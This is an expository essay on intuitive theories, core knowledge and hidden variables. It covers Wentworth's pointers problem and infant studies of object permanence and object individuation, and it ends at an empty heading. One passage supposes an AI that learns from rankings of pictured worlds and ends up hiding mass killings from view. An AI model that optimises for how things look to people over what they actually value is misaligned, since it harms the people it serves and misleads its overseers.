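# Intuitive theories and core knowledge: the hidden variables that human values depend on

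## What hidden variables are, and why values depend on them

Intuitive theories are sets of linked concepts that people use, without being taught, to explain and predict events in a domain such as the motion of objects or the behaviour of other people. Core knowledge is the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's term for a smaller set of mental systems that emerge in infancy and deal with things like objects, agents, number and places. Both go beyond what people can directly perceive. Nobody sees a belief, a cause, or the fact that a ring is the same one as yesterday, but people constantly reason about such things and care a great deal about them. Cognitive scientists study which of these unseen things people represent, how they infer them, and how much this varies with age, culture and species.

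Suppose a woman comes home and her husband smiles at her. He may be pleased to see her, or he may be hiding bad news behind a smile that no one could tell from a real one. She sees the same face either way, but she cares which is true.

Psychologists have estimated how much a genuine smile is worth to people in money. In *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour*, Heerey, Clerke and colleagues (2024) had undergraduates play a guessing game against six photographed faces. Three faces paid two Canadian cents on 80% of rounds, and the other three paid the same amount on 60%. Within each set, one face marked a win with a genuine smile, one with a polite smile, and one with a line of text over a neutral expression. The students then chose which face of a pair to play, which let the researchers separate the effect of the money from the effect of the smile. Bangor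 University's *Researchers measure the value of a smile* describes a similar game in which students chose genuinely smiling opponents even when those opponents were less likely to pay. The researchers valued a genuine smile at just over a third of a penny.

Neither game tests sincerity alone. A genuine smile typically involves both the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth and the muscle around the eye, while a polite smile involves only the first, so a student could have chosen by looking at the eyes. The faces were also photographs, and no one's happiness depended on the choice. The practised smile is a harder case because it looks the same as a genuine one.

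### The terms

The husband's face is an observable, something a mind receives directly through the senses. His pleasure is a latent or hidden variable: his wife represents it and infers it from observables, but does not observe it. A generative model is a model of how hidden variables produce what people observe. Hers might hold that he smiles broadly on 60% of the evenings when he is in good spirits and on 20% of the others. Run forwards, the model predicts smiles from moods. Bayes' rule runs it backwards, from smiles to moods:

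P(pleased | smile) = P(smile | pleased) × P(pleased) / P(smile)

Before she opens the door, she thinks it 70% likely that he is in good spirits. If he smiles broadly 60% of the time when he is in good spirits and 20% of the time when he isn't, a broad smile raises her estimate to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.06), or 87.5%. If he smiles equally often whatever his mood, the smile gives her no information and her estimate stays at 70%, but she still wants him to be happy just as much.

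Physical reasoning may have the same form. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) discusses a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare it to the physics engine of a video game, a program that computes where objects will be at the next moment from where they are now. Infants could run such a process forward to predict where an object will go when it moves out of view, and invert it to infer what they cannot see, such as an object's weight or its position behind a screen.

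An intuitive theory is more than a single link of this kind between cause and appearance. According to the entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, its parts must cohere. An account on which dogs chase squirrels, lick faces and chew bones because they descend from wolves that people domesticated is a theory, while a list of those behaviors is not. Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, notes that people can predict how things will fall, slide and ooze without training as physicists, though not perfectly. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Intuitive theories*, model such theories as probabilistic programs that generate events. *Intuitive Theories as Grammars for Causal Inference* (2010) compares them to grammars, because a causal theory generates events and guides their interpretation as a grammar does for sentences. By the age of four, according to the entry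 on causal learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children can discover variables that no one has shown them.

### Three things a person might value

A man who owns his grandfather's watch might care about it in three ways. He might care only about what he sees, in which case any watch that looked the same would be just as good. He might care about his own estimate of a hidden variable, whether the watch is his grandfather's, in which case anything that kept him confident that it was would satisfy him. Or he might care about the hidden variable itself, and want the watch to actually be his grandfather's.

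The last two are easy to confuse, but a numerical example shows the difference. Suppose the original is worth 10 to him and a perfect copy 2, and he is 90% sure that the watch in his drawer is the original. Its expected value to him is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. If a thief swaps the watch for a perfect copy and the owner doesn't notice, his estimate stays at 9.2, but by his own standard the watch in the drawer is now worth 2.

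The difference shows in his choices only if someone proposes the swap in advance. Suppose a dealer offers him a payment worth 1 to allow the swap, along with a pill that will erase his memory of the conversation. If the owner values his estimate, accepting is worth 10.2 to him and refusing is worth 9.2, so he accepts. If he values having the original, he foresees a copy in the drawer, so accepting is worth only 3 and he refuses. Without such an offer, both kinds of owner lock the drawer and consult an appraiser, so watching them would not reveal which kind either one is.

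The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar offer for a whole life. His experience machine would give a person any experiences he liked, and once inside he would not remember having plugged in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in Dan Weijers's 2014 survey and 71% in Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's 2018 survey would not plug in. Philosophers long treated this reluctance as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Inferring what is good for people from what they prefer is open to dispute, but the claim here is about what people value, and their preferences are the right sort of evidence for that.

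It is unclear how good this evidence is. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had rejected some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains the refusals. If he is right, the surveys overstate how much people care about reality itself, and an accurate measurement would have to vary the hidden fact without also asking people to give up their current lives.

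### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) makes the general argument that human values are functions of hidden variables. John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, and he asked what a system would have to learn to do that. He models a person as an idealised agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

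The agent's beliefs form a causal model, a network of variables in which causes point to their effects. Most of these variables are not observed directly. The eye receives only light, but the model contains trees, cars and other people, and even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The agent's utility depends mostly on these inferred variables, since people care about other people, not photon counts. It also depends on the variables' true values, whatever the agent believes. A person may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. In a later comment on his essay, Wentworth adds the example of paying to have one's name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. The customer would mind very much if the engraver left the name off, despite never finding out.

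This is mathematically ordinary. The agent maximises the expectation of u(X), where X stands for all the variables in its model, and no one ever has to learn the value of u. The agent doesn't even have to compute it. If utility is a sum of terms f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the agent only has to compare the expected value of f(X₃) under each option. A person can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him.

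A variable in the agent's model may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be content merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish. The general question, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem, is what in the world, if anything, the hidden variables in a person's model correspond to, and what "correspond" means. He thinks some of them surely do correspond to something. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, so a mind quite unlike a human one could find the same pattern. This idea is behind the technical notion of a natural latent.

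Someone who helps a person by relying on that person's model of the world inherits its mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person values. Asking people what they prefer does not solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the system infers that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

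### Several problems under one name

Replies to the essay have separated difficulties that it treats together. One is that people cannot evaluate their own values. Nobody can survey a whole world, so it is hard even to define a more accurate evaluation.

Behaviour also does not determine values, as with the two owners of the watch. Wentworth gives the example of people whom one's choices will never affect, since no choice can show how much one cares about them. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, accepts that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, but argues that human values have a rational structure, so an observer can infer some of them from others. That would narrow the gap between behaviour and values, but it would not obviously help with a value unconnected to anything else the person wants.

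The pointers problem proper is a mismatch between concepts. For example, people speak of depression as one hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, while many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying cause. If they are right, a person's wish for a friend's depression to be gone still has meaning, but it needs translating. One proposal is to judge translations by the person's own standards. He may reasonably trust an expert to judge how depressed his friend is better than he can himself. He wants the expert's judgment to be true, and agreement with his own opinion wouldn't ensure that, since the expert could get it by persuading him.

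Values that depend on ghosts are less of a problem than they seem, at least for most people. Someone who lights incense for the dead and then stops believing in ghosts still has nearly all his other values, and some idea of how to go on. The problem is harder for a person whose reasons for honesty and diligence all depend on his ancestors' approval, and who does not trust his own first reaction to learning that their spirits don't exist.

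In a review posted under *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the essay gives the person a fixed model of the world, although people learn. She sketches a remedy that starts with a coarse model whose states carry the values, so that r(c) is the value of coarse state c. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its own states to the coarse ones, and a detailed state s has the value r(ι(s)). For the owner of the watch, the coarse states might be "the watch in the drawer is my grandfather's" and "it is not", and any theory of what watches are made of maps onto those two. He can then change his mind about metal, atoms and burglars and still want the same thing. The drawback is that the coarse model never changes, so it must allow in advance for however the world turns out. If all its states contain ghosts, for example, it cannot represent a world without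 them.

### Core knowledge and intuitive theories

Whether people have anything like a fixed coarse model is partly an empirical matter, and the best candidate for one is core knowledge. Spelke places it between perception and belief. Like perception, it works from birth, automatically and without awareness. Like belief, it concerns things that no one can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched. She proposes six systems:

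- Objects: solid bodies that hold together, and that persist and move on continuous paths even when out of sight.
- Places: the distances and directions that connect parts of the surroundings, which animals and people use to find their way.
- Number: the approximate sizes of sets, which infants can compare, add and subtract.
- Form: the shapes and functions of kinds of things, perhaps especially plants.
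- Agents: beings that cause their own movements and act efficiently to reach goals.
- Social beings: individuals who share attention and emotion with one another and form lasting bonds.

Researchers disagree about how many core knowledge systems there are. Cain notes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that the psychologist Susan Carey counts three, for objects, agents and number, while others would add one for substances such as liquids.

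Intuitive theories are richer than core knowledge, and on this account people learn them. They may draw on core knowledge, as an adult's everyday physics draws on the infant's grasp of solid objects, but they contain concepts that no core system supplies. The owner of the watch needs a sense that objects persist, but he also needs some idea of inheritance, of copies, and of why a thing's past should matter. Core knowledge changes little with age, but learning can completely reorganise an intuitive theory, though old beliefs can linger after they are refuted. An intuitive theory can also lead a person to believe in things that do not exist. Carey's list of things people represent without observing them, which Cain quotes, includes gods and ghosts alongside beliefs, protons and numbers.

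Alison Gopnik and others do not accept the division between core knowledge and intuitive theories. They hold that infants have theories too, which differ from an adult's in content but not in kind and can be revised given the right experience. If Spelke is right, a value that rests on a core variable, such as the persistence of an object, should survive most of what a person later learns. On Gopnik's view, experience could in principle revise even the core variables that values rest on.

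### Finding the variable

To learn which hidden variable a value depends on, a researcher first names a candidate. For the watch, it might be numerical identity (being the same object over time, not just an exact duplicate), the grandfather's touch, or the price at auction. The researcher then runs a dissociation test, which keeps the appearance fixed and changes the hidden variable, or the reverse, to see which one the judgement follows. Next, the researcher looks for the limits, such as whether the owner would still want the watch after a jeweller had replaced every part, and whether he feels the same way about his toaster. Finally, the researcher checks whether the results hold across ages, societies and species.

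Finally, we need to check whether the variable is in the owner's mind at all. A computer model with a variable for "same watch" might predict every choice he makes even if he follows a simpler rule, such as trusting that whatever is in the drawer is what he put there.

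## Tests that show a mind represents something it cannot see

Researchers can use a dissociation test to check whether a person represents a hidden variable such as "same watch", which they cannot observe directly. They can also use it with five-month-olds, who cannot answer questions. In its full form, the test has four cells, which cross two appearances with two hidden facts. If the response changes when only the hidden fact changes, and stays the same when only the appearance changes, it follows the hidden variable.

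A subject can respond to a hidden fact only if it has learned of it somehow, usually from earlier events. The test therefore keeps the final scene the same and varies what came before. In *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, researchers showed infants of 8 and 12 months an animation in which a ball went behind one screen and later behind another. One screen then dropped to reveal an empty space. The infants saw the same empty space whether the ball had last gone behind that screen or the other one, but it should have surprised them only in the first case. Any difference in how long they looked must come from what they remembered. However, an infant could remember where it last saw the ball and notice a mismatch without believing that the ball still existed.

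### What a subject can do at each age

Infants of three or four months can do little except look, so researchers measure how long they look. In a habituation procedure, a researcher shows the same event repeatedly until the infant's looking time drops, often by half, and then shows something different. If looking time rises again, the infant has noticed a difference. The violation-of-expectation method compares how long infants look at an event that fits some hidden fact and at one that the fact makes impossible or odd. Longer looking at the odd event is evidence that the infant represents the fact, but only if nothing else makes that event more interesting.

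Tests of anticipatory looking measure where the eyes go before the outcome. T.G.R. Bower and his colleagues reported in 1971 that when an object moved behind a screen and stopped there, two-month-olds looked towards the place it would have reached had it kept moving. Because such a look comes before the outcome, it can't be a reaction to a strange one. But Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman pointed out in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985) that an infant whose eyes are already following an object may just keep moving them.

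By about 14 months, infants can search for hidden objects. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* adapts a task in which an infant watches someone put two, three or four objects into an opaque box and take some out, and can then reach in. Infants search longer when an object is still inside, although the box looks the same. Searching, unlike looking, requires the infant to act on what it represents. A short search is harder to interpret, because the infant may have forgotten the object or lost interest.

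Searching can also show whether infants expect an object to have a hidden property. In *14- to 16-Month-Olds Attend to Distinct Labels in an Inductive Reasoning Task*, researchers gave infants one object that did something unexpected and another they had secretly disabled. An infant who keeps trying to make the disabled object work presumably expects it to share the property. In a baseline condition, the researchers disabled both objects to measure how much infants fiddle with objects without having seen the property.

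Somewhat older children can choose between two options by pointing. The chance of guessing correctly is known exactly, so a child who guesses on four trials gets all four right one time in 16. Researchers have to vary which side the correct option is on, because a child may prefer one side. A choice is closer to a preference than a long look is. But a child who chooses correctly may be using another cue that correlates with the hidden variable, and one who chooses wrongly may have misunderstood the question.

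Researchers can use stories to ask adults, and children who can follow them, about cases that no one could stage. For example, a vet alters an animal until it looks like another species, a newborn grows up among animals of a different kind, or a machine makes an exact copy of a treasured object. The researcher states the hidden fact, so it is easy to vary separately from appearance. The answers can therefore show that a judgement depends on the hidden fact, but not how people would work out that fact for themselves. People may also misjudge what they would do in such a situation, which was one problem with Nozick's experience machine.

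### The rotating screen

The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that, for them, an object out of sight no longer exists. Others suspected that young infants cannot yet do one thing in order to do another, such as lifting a cloth to get a toy. Baillargeon and colleagues therefore designed a test that required no reaching.

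Twenty-one infants took part, aged from 4 months 24 days to 5 months 26 days, with an average age of 5 months 12 days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap facing a wooden screen hinged to the floor along its lower edge. The screen swung up and away through 180 degrees and back, like a drawbridge. The infant watched the screen move with nothing behind it until looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half its initial level, which took about seven trials.

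The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, then came back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it. The switch looked like a flicker of the lights. The two events alternated for up to three trials each, and a trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds or had looked for two minutes. The people timing the looks could not see the events, and the parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

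By this point the infants had seen the full swing many times, so infants who did not take the hidden box into account should have looked longer at the new, shorter swing. Instead, they looked longer at the full swing (p = 0.0004). If they did so because the full swing was impossible, they had to represent two things they could not see: that the box was still there, and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

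In a control experiment, 22 other infants saw the same two swings with the box off to one side, so both swings were possible. They showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). Those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.

The researchers published these looking times only as a graph. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reported looking times in seconds for a similar experiment, in which the shorter swing was 112 degrees and the control group watched both swings with no box behind the screen.

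| Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box in the way | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3½ to 4 months, box in the way, quick to habituate | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
| 3½ to 4 months, box in the way, slow to habituate | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |

The younger infants showed no effect as a group. Baillargeon divided them into fast and slow habituators after looking at the data, which weakens the result. But she then tested 24 more infants with a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box and found the same difference between the two groups.

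### Familiarity and motion

Infants sometimes prefer familiar events to new ones. According to a model that Hunter and Ames published in 1988, an infant's interest in an event rises with exposure while the infant is still taking it in, and then falls. In the 1985 experiment, the impossible event was the full swing, which the infants had already seen, so infants who were still taking it in may have looked at it longer because it was familiar.

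Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this into a simple model. Start with an infant's general level of looking, L. Add S if the swing differs from the one the infant habituated to, and subtract S if it is the same. Do likewise with B for the presence or absence of the block, and add P if the event is impossible or subtract it if not. For an infant habituated to the full swing alone, the predicted looking times are:

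impossible event = L − S + B + P

possible event = L + S + B − P

The difference is 2P − 2S, so infants could look longer at the impossible event because impossibility attracts them (P is positive) or because they prefer the familiar swing (S is negative). We can't tell which from the 1985 experiment alone.

Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events and then tested each infant on four. Adding a term for whether the event was possible barely improved their model of looking times (p = 0.92). The 12 infants who had seen only the screen's full swing, as in the 1985 study, looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and the impossible one for 13.9, but this difference was not significant. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, the researchers varied the number of showings before the test. Infants looked longer at the impossible event after three showings of the full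 swing, but longer at the possible one after seven.

Another rival explanation is that infants look longer at the 180-degree swing because it involves more movement than the 120-degree one. Bogartz and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Rivera, Wakeley and Langer in which infants looked longer at a 180-degree swing than at a 112-degree one with no block present. The infants in Bogartz and colleagues' own study showed no such preference.

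Familiarity can evidently produce the pattern found in 1985, but it is less clear that it did so in that study. Baillargeon's infants had the same habituation whether or not a box was in the way, but they preferred the full swing only when there was a box. Neither familiarity nor motion readily explains why the preference disappears without the box. The infants who habituated fastest were the most likely to have lost interest in the familiar swing, yet they were the ones who looked longer at the impossible event.

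Even if the infants were responding to the box, they may not have believed that it existed while hidden. Meltzoff and Moore, whom Bogartz and colleagues quote, proposed that infants remember the box in its place and look longer when they see the place without it. This explanation requires memory, but no idea of a permanent object.

### The dispute over looking time

The developmental psychologist Marshall Haith was an early critic of such inferences. He suggested in 1988 that short-lived afterimages might explain some results, and argued in 1998 for explaining infants' looking in terms of perception. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, concluded that researchers should stop using the method.

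Paulus ranks looking methods by how much a researcher has to assume. If infants look longer at one of two pictures, the researcher can conclude with almost no further assumptions that they can tell the pictures apart. Habituation adds assumptions about memory. The violation-of-expectation method also requires the researcher to know which features infants attend to, which of them count as new, and that a longer look means surprise. Paulus's main example is a study of whether 15-month-olds understand that another person's belief can be false. Boxes and a toy watermelon slice moved by themselves in the study, and the researchers had to assume that this would not distract the infants.

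In *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2023) defend the method against common criticisms and warn against dismissing five decades of findings in advance. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) also defend it, in a direct reply to Paulus. The objection about piled-up assumptions is strongest for elaborate scenes with several characters. It is much weaker for designs like the one with the ball and two screens, where infants see the same final picture on both kinds of trial.

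The best general evidence is a meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37). They also looked 1.7 seconds (0.24 standard deviations) longer at events that were only visually new than at the last event before the test. The effect of visual novelty was larger after full habituation, while the effect of unexpectedness did not depend on habituation and was smaller in older infants. Since different factors changed the two effects, infants' surprise does not seem to be only a response to visual novelty.

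Kunin and colleagues found no sign that full habituation reduced the effect. It should have done so if infants looked at unexpected events because they had not finished taking in the familiar parts, so this finding also counts against the familiarity explanation as a general account of the method. However, the average covers many kinds of studies, so a familiarity preference could still explain particular experiments.

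In *ManyBabies 5*, Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023) plan to test the Hunter and Ames model of when infants prefer the familiar. Many laboratories will take part, and the study will vary the infants' age and the familiarity and complexity of the stimulus. The team wrote the manuscript before collecting data, so it contains predictions but no results.

### What sixteen infants can show

Infants are hard to recruit and soon get fussy, so samples are small. When each infant sees both events, the researcher takes the difference between each infant's two looking times. The effect size d is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. With n infants, the test statistic is t = d × √n.

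With 16 infants, t must exceed 2.13 to reach the usual 5% threshold, which requires an observed effect of at least 2.13 / 4 = 0.53 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the true effect must be about 0.75 standard deviations. The average effect in Kunin and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.29. If an infant's two looking times correlate at about 0.5, the 0.29 and 0.75 figures are comparable, and a 16-infant study has about a 19% chance of detecting an average effect. An 80% chance would require about 95 infants. The studies in the meta-analysis had 25 infants on average, which gives a chance of a little under 30%.

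A null result from 16 infants is weak evidence that there is no effect, whether it comes from an original study or a failed replication. Bogartz and colleagues ran 12 infants in the 1985 condition and could easily have missed a real effect. A significant result from a study this small probably overstates the effect. If the true effect is 0.29 and only an observed effect above 0.53 counts as significant, every significant 16-infant study overstates the effect by a factor of at least 1.8. If journals prefer significant results, the literature will look more consistent than it should. Kunin and colleagues found signs of this publication bias with one statistical test but not with another.

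The rotating-screen effect may be larger than average. In Baillargeon's 1987 experiment, the 11.5-second difference in looking time was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the 1985 significance test counted each infant's repeated looks separately, so it had 83 degrees of freedom from only 21 infants. A test with one difference score per infant would usually be stricter.

### Criteria for a convincing case

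The final scene of the test should look the same whatever the hidden fact is. The rotating-screen experiment does not meet this standard because the screen's two swings look different, so its conclusion depends on the comparison with the control group.

The researcher should also name the rival cue and build a condition in which it would lead to a different result from the hidden variable. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* (Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2018) describes a false-belief experiment that Burnside and colleagues repeated with a toy crane in place of the person. Infants produced the same pattern of looking, although adults did not credit the crane with beliefs. Either the looking had nothing to do with beliefs, or infants attribute beliefs far more widely than adults do.

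If a mind represents a hidden variable, that representation should affect more than one kind of response. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) reports that infants both look longer and explore more after an unexpected event. Pupil widening agrees less well with looking time. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil widening and found expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10 months, which is twice the age of the infants in the rotating-screen experiment. Pupil widening may be a less sensitive measure than looking time, or looking times may have misled researchers about younger infants.

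Finally, laboratories with no stake in the result should be able to replicate it. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues count 15 violation-of-expectation papers on false belief, 11 of them by Baillargeon and her former students, and report that independent attempts have mostly failed. These failures do not imply misconduct. *Publication standards in infancy research* (Rubio-Fernández, 2019) reviewed 15 such studies and found no sign in their p-values that researchers had adjusted their analyses to reach significance, but the experiments differed in many parameters, such as when to end a trial.

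ManyBabies addresses both problems by having many laboratories agree on a design in advance. *Improving the generalizability of infant psychological research* (Visser, Bergmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the collaboration as spanning 47 countries. Two of its projects concern beliefs and infants' judgements of helpful and unhelpful characters. ManyBabies favours improved versions of an experiment over exact copies, because an exact copy would reproduce the original's flaws in every laboratory.

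## How infants decide how many objects there are and which is which

An infant may remember that a ball is behind a screen. If a ball then comes out the other side, it could be the same ball or a second one. The two cases look alike, so the answer depends on a hidden variable, a solid, bounded body that goes on existing out of sight. Working out how many such bodies there are is called object individuation, and deciding whether one of them is the body seen earlier is called a judgement of numerical identity.

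The number also depends on what you count. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants’ Metaphysics*, give the example of a pack of cards, which contains 52 cards, four suits or billions of molecules. Philosophers use the word sortal for a concept that determines what counts as one thing and what counts as the same thing later. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly is still the same animal, but not the same caterpillar. Xu and Carey asked which sortals infants have.

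### Cohesion, continuity and contact

Spelke holds that infants pick out objects by a few principles. One is cohesion, which means that an object's parts stay together as it moves. According to a review by Rips and Hespos (2015), infants who can keep count of solid objects lose count of piles of sand handled the same way. A pile of sand can scatter or merge with another pile, so it is not an object in Spelke's sense.

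Continuity means that an object cannot get from one place to another without passing through the space between. In 1986, Spelke and Kestenbaum tested whether four-month-olds expect this, using two screens separated by a gap. An object came out from behind the left screen and went back, then an identical object did the same at the right screen. Nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenters removed the screens, infants looked longer at one object than at two, although they normally preferred to look at two. The objects looked the same, so infants could only have inferred that there were two from the fact that nothing crossed the gap. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues developed the method further in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (1995).

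Contact means one object can change another's motion only by touching it. In 1987, Leslie and Keeble showed six-month-olds a film in which one shape hit another, which moved off at once. Playing the film backwards, which swapped the shapes' roles, revived the infants' interest more than reversing a film in which the second shape moved only after a delay. Kaldy and Leslie (2005) cite the study as evidence that infants recognise the causal roles of objects. The study does not show that infants rule out pushing at a distance, because the shapes touched in both films.

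### A duck, a ball and one screen

Xu and Carey first repeated the continuity test with 24 ten-month-olds. Infants who had seen nothing cross the gap looked at one object for 9.3 seconds and at two for 7.5 seconds. Infants who had seen an object cross the gap looked longer at two objects, perhaps only because two objects were new to them.

The experimenters then used a single wide screen. A toy duck came out on the left and went back, then a foam ball came out on the right and went back. A single object could have moved from one side to the other behind the screen, so the movements no longer showed how many objects there were. Adults still infer two objects because they know that a duck does not turn into a ball. After several appearances, the experimenter removed the screen to show either both toys or only one.

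Ten-month-olds find two different toys more interesting than one. A baseline group, who saw the same final scenes without the toys' earlier appearances, looked much longer at two toys than at one. An infant who expected two objects should therefore show a weaker preference for two than the baseline group, but would not necessarily prefer one. In a further condition, the experimenter briefly showed both toys at once, one on each side of the screen, before they came out one at a time. The table gives looking times in the main conditions, including those from a later experiment with familiar things such as a bottle and a ball.

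| Infants | What they saw first | One object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | No appearances (baseline) | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| 10 months | Toys in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 10 months | Toys together, then in turn | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |
| 10 months | Familiar objects in turn | 6.9 s | 10.7 s |
| 12 months | No appearances (baseline) | 8.1 s | 11.5 s |
| 12 months | Familiar objects in turn | 8.7 s | 7.7 s |

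Ten-month-olds who saw the toys only one at a time preferred to look at two toys, just as they would have if they had not seen the toys appear. Ten-month-olds who had seen the toys side by side lost this preference, and twelve-month-olds lost it even without seeing the toys side by side.

The evidence that ten-month-olds fail comes from more than one small group. Xu and Carey tested 60 ten-month-olds in four versions of the task without the side-by-side view, and 50 of them looked longer at two objects. Infants behaved differently in versions that used the same method but included the side-by-side view. Xu and Carey had also expected the infants to pass, so their expectations are unlikely to have produced the failure.

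The infants could evidently tell the toys apart, even though they did not conclude that there were two things behind the screen. In one experiment, they could look at each toy for as long as they liked when it came out. Those who saw duck after duck soon got bored, but those who saw a duck and a ball alternate did not. Xu and Carey think such infants probably leave open whether there is one object or two, as an adult might after seeing a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a similar one in the same place that evening. The infants may instead represent one object that is sometimes duck-shaped and sometimes ball-shaped.

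These results fit Xu and Carey's object-first hypothesis that infants begin with the general sortal "object", whose rules concern place and path, and only later acquire sortals such as "duck" or "cup". Infants need experience to learn the rules for a particular kind. A big change in shape means a different cup, but a hand changes shape all the time and is still the same hand. An infant could learn this about hands by tracking a single hand along a continuous path.

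Infants show the same pattern when they search as when they look. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, let infants of 10 to 12 months reach into a box and measured how long they kept searching after it had been secretly emptied. Twelve-month-olds who had seen a toy telephone and a toy book come out one at a time kept searching for the missing one, but ten-month-olds did not.

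Words may help infants tell objects apart. Among 23 ten-month-olds, the 13 whose parents thought they understood at most one of the words for the test objects looked at two objects for 10.1 seconds and at one for 6.3. The ten who understood two or three of the words looked at each scene for 6.0 seconds. Xu and Carey call this result preliminary because the study was not designed to test it. Xu later found that nine-month-olds pass if an experimenter names each toy as it appears. This suggests that labels can help infants tell objects apart, and not just that advanced infants are better at both learning words and telling objects apart.

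### Easier tasks that younger infants pass

Evidence contradicts the strict form of the object-first hypothesis. Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024), in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*, review studies in which infants of nine or ten months pass the same kind of test with a doll and a toy dog, and with a ball that moves by itself and an identical ball that a hand carries. Infants evidently use some broad categories, such as human and self-moving, before they use "duck" or "cup".

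Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, challenged the claim that ten-month-olds cannot use an object's features to count objects. They suspected that the task behind this claim was too demanding, so they used a simpler one. A block went behind a wide screen, and a ball came out at the other side and stopped in view. The screen then dropped to show nothing behind it. Infants of 7.5 months looked longer at the empty space than they did when the same ball had gone in and come out, so they seem to have inferred that the block should still be there.

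In *Object individuation*, Wilcox (1999) used a related method in which a large ball goes behind a screen and a small ball comes out. The screen is too narrow to hide both balls, and young infants notice that something is wrong. Wilcox argued that infants use size and shape to tell objects apart by about 4.5 months, pattern by 7.5 months and colour by about a year.

A 7.5-month-old can pass one test with a block and a ball, while a ten-month-old fails another with a duck and a ball. Lin and colleagues describe three explanations, two of which are the kind account and the mapping account. On the kind account, which Xu and Carey favour, infants need to know that an object cannot change from one kind into another before they can infer that there are two objects. On the mapping account, which Wilcox and Baillargeon favour, infants do count two objects but cannot easily carry a feature-based representation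 from the hiding event to the scene after it.

*Catastrophic Individuation Failures in Infancy* (Stavans, Lin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a two-system account to reconcile the findings. In this account, an object-file system opens a temporary record for each object, noting what and where it is, and separates objects only by category. A physical-reasoning system predicts how events will unfold and can also use features such as shape. When a ten-month-old sees a toy duck and a ball, the object-file system opens one record, since both are lifeless, non-human objects, while the physical-reasoning system infers two objects. The mismatch does not matter while the event continues, but when it ends, infants can store a record of it only if the two counts match.

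In Wilcox and Baillargeon's test, the ball is beside the screen and the block is behind it. Because the toys are in different places, the object-file system can open a second record, so the counts match. In Xu and Carey's test, both toys are behind the screen, the counts do not match, and the infant keeps no record.

An infant who is unsure whether a screen hides one object or two should still be surprised to find none, but an infant with no record of any object should not be. In one test, twelve-month-olds watched two cups that differed only in pattern come out from behind a screen in turn. They did not look longer when the screen dropped to show an empty stage, although they did when they had seen a single cup come out on both sides. In another test, nine-month-olds saw a toy wolf and a ball come out of a box in turn and go back in. They showed no surprise when an experimenter shook the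 box and it made no sound.

### Labels that last only a moment

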